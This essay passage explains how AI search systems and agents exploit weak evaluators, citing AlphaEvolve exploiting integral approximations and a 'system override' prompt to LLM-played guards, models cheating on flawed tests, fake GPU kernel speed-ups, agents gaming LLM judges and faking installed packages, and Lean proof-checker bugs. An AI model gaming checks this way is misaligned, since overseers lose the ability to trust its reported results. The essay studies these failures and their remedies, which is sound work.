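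An evaluator can also mark down a correct answer, and then cheating may be the only way to get a full score. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle in which a player may ask two yes-or-no questions of guards, some of whom lie, to find a prize of $110. A cheap language model played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should always win, but it earned only $83 on average because the model misunderstood the convoluted questions. Later programs instead told the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, and earned the full $110. Similarly, *EvilGenie* (2025) found nine programming problems whose tests did not fit the problem statement, for example by expecting a 0 where the statement required positive numbers. Models cheated much more often on these problems than on the others.

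### Tests on a sample of the inputs

An evaluator can accept a wrong answer if it tests a condition at only some points. Georgiev and colleagues name such approximations as one source of what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. The function $(x-1)(x-2)$ passes because it is zero at 1 and 2 and positive at every other whole number, but its value at 1.5 is −0.25.

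They also saw the effect of a narrow sample in a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an $n \times n$ grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered, using as few tiles as possible. If $n$ is a perfect square, the minimum is $n + 2\sqrt{n} - 3$, which is 45 tiles for a 36 by 36 grid. The prompt specified a method that works for every $n$, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. The evolved program was optimal for those sizes but inconsistent for others, much as the packing rule c14 was excellent only on lists like those it had evolved on.

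Sakana's researchers found the same weakness in KernelBench, a standard set of GPU coding tasks that tests each kernel with a single configuration of inputs. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The researchers then built a stricter test program that varies the inputs and starting states and measures time in several ways.

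### Numerical error

Computers usually round numbers, so a checker has to accept small errors. But Lange and colleagues mention that the correct outputs of some KernelBench tasks are tiny. If a checker accepts errors of up to 0.00001 and every correct output is smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass.

Georgiev and colleagues met a more elaborate version in the first problem they tried. AlphaEvolve had to propose a function $f \ge 0$ that makes

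$$\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx \;\Big/\; \Big(\int f(x)\,dx\Big)^2$$

as large as possible. Mathematicians had already proved that this number cannot exceed 0.411, yet AlphaEvolve always ended up with impossibly high scores. It had found highly irregular functions that exploited the way the evaluator approximated the integrals. A simpler example shows why this is possible. Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at ten points. If the curve has a height of 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else, the estimate is 1 and the true area is 0.

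The researchers write that next time they would allow only functions that are constant on intervals of a fixed width. One height per interval then gives the exact area. This restriction had worked on similar problems, but they did not go back to test it on this one.

Another problem was whether eight infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another, as seven can. AlphaEvolve could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so from the start the evaluator required all contacts to lie inside a cube with sides 100 times the cylinders' radius. AlphaEvolve then reduced the total error to about $10^{-23}$ for seven cylinders, but could not get it below 0.003 for eight.

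The proved limit of 0.411 made the false scores easy to recognise. Where there is no such limit, a surprising score may be genuine. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what Georgiev and colleagues believed to be the complete answer. They examined the polynomials it had used and saw that they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. Despite the loopholes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for 23 of the study's 67 problems and equalled them for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

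### Correct answers to the wrong problem

A checker without any faults can still approve a bad decision, because it tests only what somebody wrote down. Here is an invented example. A van has to make 12 deliveries, each of which takes 10 minutes to unload, and the law allows the driver to work nine hours a day. There are three possible routes:

| Route | Distance | Driving time | Driving and unloading |
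|---|---|---|---|
| Hill roads | 300 km | 10 h | 12 h |
| Main roads | 330 km | 8 h | 10 h |
| Motorway | 400 km | 6.5 h | 8.5 h |

A company asks for the shortest route that visits every customer. The solver returns a route over hill roads with a proof that no shorter one exists, and the checker correctly accepts both, but the driver would have to work 12 hours to complete the route.

Somebody notices and adds a nine-hour limit on driving. The solver now returns the main-road route, again with a valid proof of optimality, but the driver still works ten hours because unloading counts as work. The solver returns the motorway route, which is 100 km longer than the first answer, only when total working time is limited.

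Understanding the solver would not have helped, since a textbook algorithm would have returned the same routes. The company needed someone who knew the law. Optimisation also makes such mistakes more likely. Obeying a rule usually makes a route longer, so if the formal problem omits the rule, routes that break it tend to score best.

Models can also learn to exploit a check during training. In the tasks in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), a model has to find a general rule that covers a set of positive examples and none of the negative ones. A list of the positive examples also meets this condition, and the models learned to use such shortcuts instead of looking for a rule.

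In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) planted an error of this kind. The Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version required the sum minus the number to be zero, but Lean rounds negative differences between natural numbers up to zero. Since 3 + 3 − 20 then counts as 0, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this condition for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Six proof checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true, but that statement is not the Goldbach conjecture.

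### What each remedy leaves for people to understand

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve, says that mathematicians still have to design evaluators "whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". Similarly, with the common remedies for weak checks, users no longer have to understand the learned method, but somebody has to understand the check or the problem statement, which is usually much smaller than the method.

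| Remedy | What people still have to get right |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | The formula that the checker evaluates |
| A formally verified checker | The definition of a correct answer, and the software around the checker |
| Hidden test instances | Which instances resemble real use |
| A second, independent checker | The specification that both checkers share |
| Human review of the problem statement | What the users want, and which laws and physical limits apply |

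Exact arithmetic is slow. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. A search can explore with the fast evaluator if the exact one confirms the final answer. Guaranteed results may also be weaker than estimates. In a three-dimensional version of the problem of moving a sofa round a corner, the researchers looked for the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns. They divided the object into small cells, moved it in tiny steps and counted only the cells that stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, while their estimate is 1.84. Sometimes a short proof can replace exact arithmetic. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, but rounding made them overlap very slightly. A mathematical argument shows that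 if the overlap is small enough, an arrangement without any overlap exists.

A formally verified checker can still have bugs in the parts its proof does not cover. The lean4lean project is building such a checker for Lean. Its proof did not yet cover the kind of definition involved in the Collatz case, and its code had the same bug because the programmers had modelled that part on the original kernel. De Moura writes that completing the proof would have exposed the bug. Faults can also lie outside the kernel. Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed that Lean accepted a nonsensical proof because of a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The developers have since fixed it.

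Running a second checker helps most if different people wrote it. The false disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, but only in a version that was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. To pass both checkers, the proof had to exploit both bugs at once. A later AI-assisted search found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. But as the Goldbach experiment shows, more checkers do not help if the statement itself is wrong.

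Language models make weaker second checkers. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes a system in which a second agent reads every candidate and excludes suspected cheats from further evolution. Lange and colleagues trained prompts for three such reviewers, which judged kernels correctly in 73 to 82 per cent of cases, so the kernels that pass still have to run on real hardware. An agent can also learn to exploit a language-model judge used in its training. In *Gaia2* (2026), the agent learned to fill its answers with complicated code until the judge wrongly approved them. Adding a check on the style of the answers stopped this. The researchers also tested their verifier by altering correct solutions in ways they knew would either keep them correct or make them wrong, and checking whether the verifier judged them correctly.

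Hidden test instances reveal programs that have adapted to the visible ones. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of runs in which agents optimised code against an easily computed score while the researchers kept a separate set of realistic tasks. A gap between the two results shows that some gains exist only in the score. Hidden instances are still a sample, and they lose their value if people use the results to guide further searches. Freivalds' test avoids the second problem because the checker draws new random digits after receiving the answer.

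Reviewing a problem statement can take far less work than reviewing a method. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and a machine needed 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory to check it. The theorem itself fits on one line. That line still needs a careful reader, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) demonstrates with a version that says

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n \quad\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \ge 3.$$

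The statement is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This error would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. Errors that make a statement too easy are more dangerous because Lean can accept a proof of it.

Other statements are much longer. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in the version that the company Axiom proved. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded, since a definition that left out a real group would probably have made the theorem false. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code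 did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted it could easily assume so.

### When the specification is as hard as the method

Moving the difficulty from the method to the specification helps only if the specification is easier to get right, which may not be true for open-ended tasks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks in which AI agents do practical work on a computer, such as installing or repairing software. Models that had seen only the task description could cheat the checks on 323 of the tasks (16 per cent). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), another audit, found exploits in 22 per cent of 1,860 tasks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in the widely used benchmark Terminal Bench 2.0.

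Checking that a program was installed is harder than it seems, because the check has to distinguish a working program from everything that looks like one. In one task, agents could pass with a fake package, a fake process or a fake program file, so blocking one of these left the others available. Both groups therefore repeatedly search for exploits and repair the check. After each repair, someone also has to confirm that genuine solutions still pass. Even when a search finds no more exploits, some may still exist.

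*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text, which a faithful translation into a formal language requires, is harder than deciding whether a program ever stops, so no algorithm can do it for all texts. The paper also argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. That leaves the formal theorem intact, but readers cannot treat Lean's approval as a check of each written step. Like Rice's theorem, the general result rules out only a method that works in every case, so a mathematician can still compare one formal statement with its plain-language version.

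In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) doubts that people can leave the method to a machine and simply ask for the answers they need. He argues that people who do not understand a subject well enough cannot tell which answers to ask for. The delivery company did not know that it had to ask about unloading time. Studying a method can also show what the specification should mention, which for the packing rule c12 includes the size of the smallest item.

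These objections matter more for some tasks than for others. A correct matrix product can be defined completely in one line. The constraints on a delivery route may fill a few pages, but most come from laws and contracts that people can look up. A good hospital rota is harder to define, because it has to respect rest periods and qualifications, share unpopular shifts fairly, keep certain colleagues apart and put new nurses on shift with experienced ones. Experienced planners know many such requirements but have never written them down, and getting a complete list right might take as long as developing a method for making rotas. Until someone writes that list, a checker can reject rotas that break the rules already written down, and a planner has to judge the rest.
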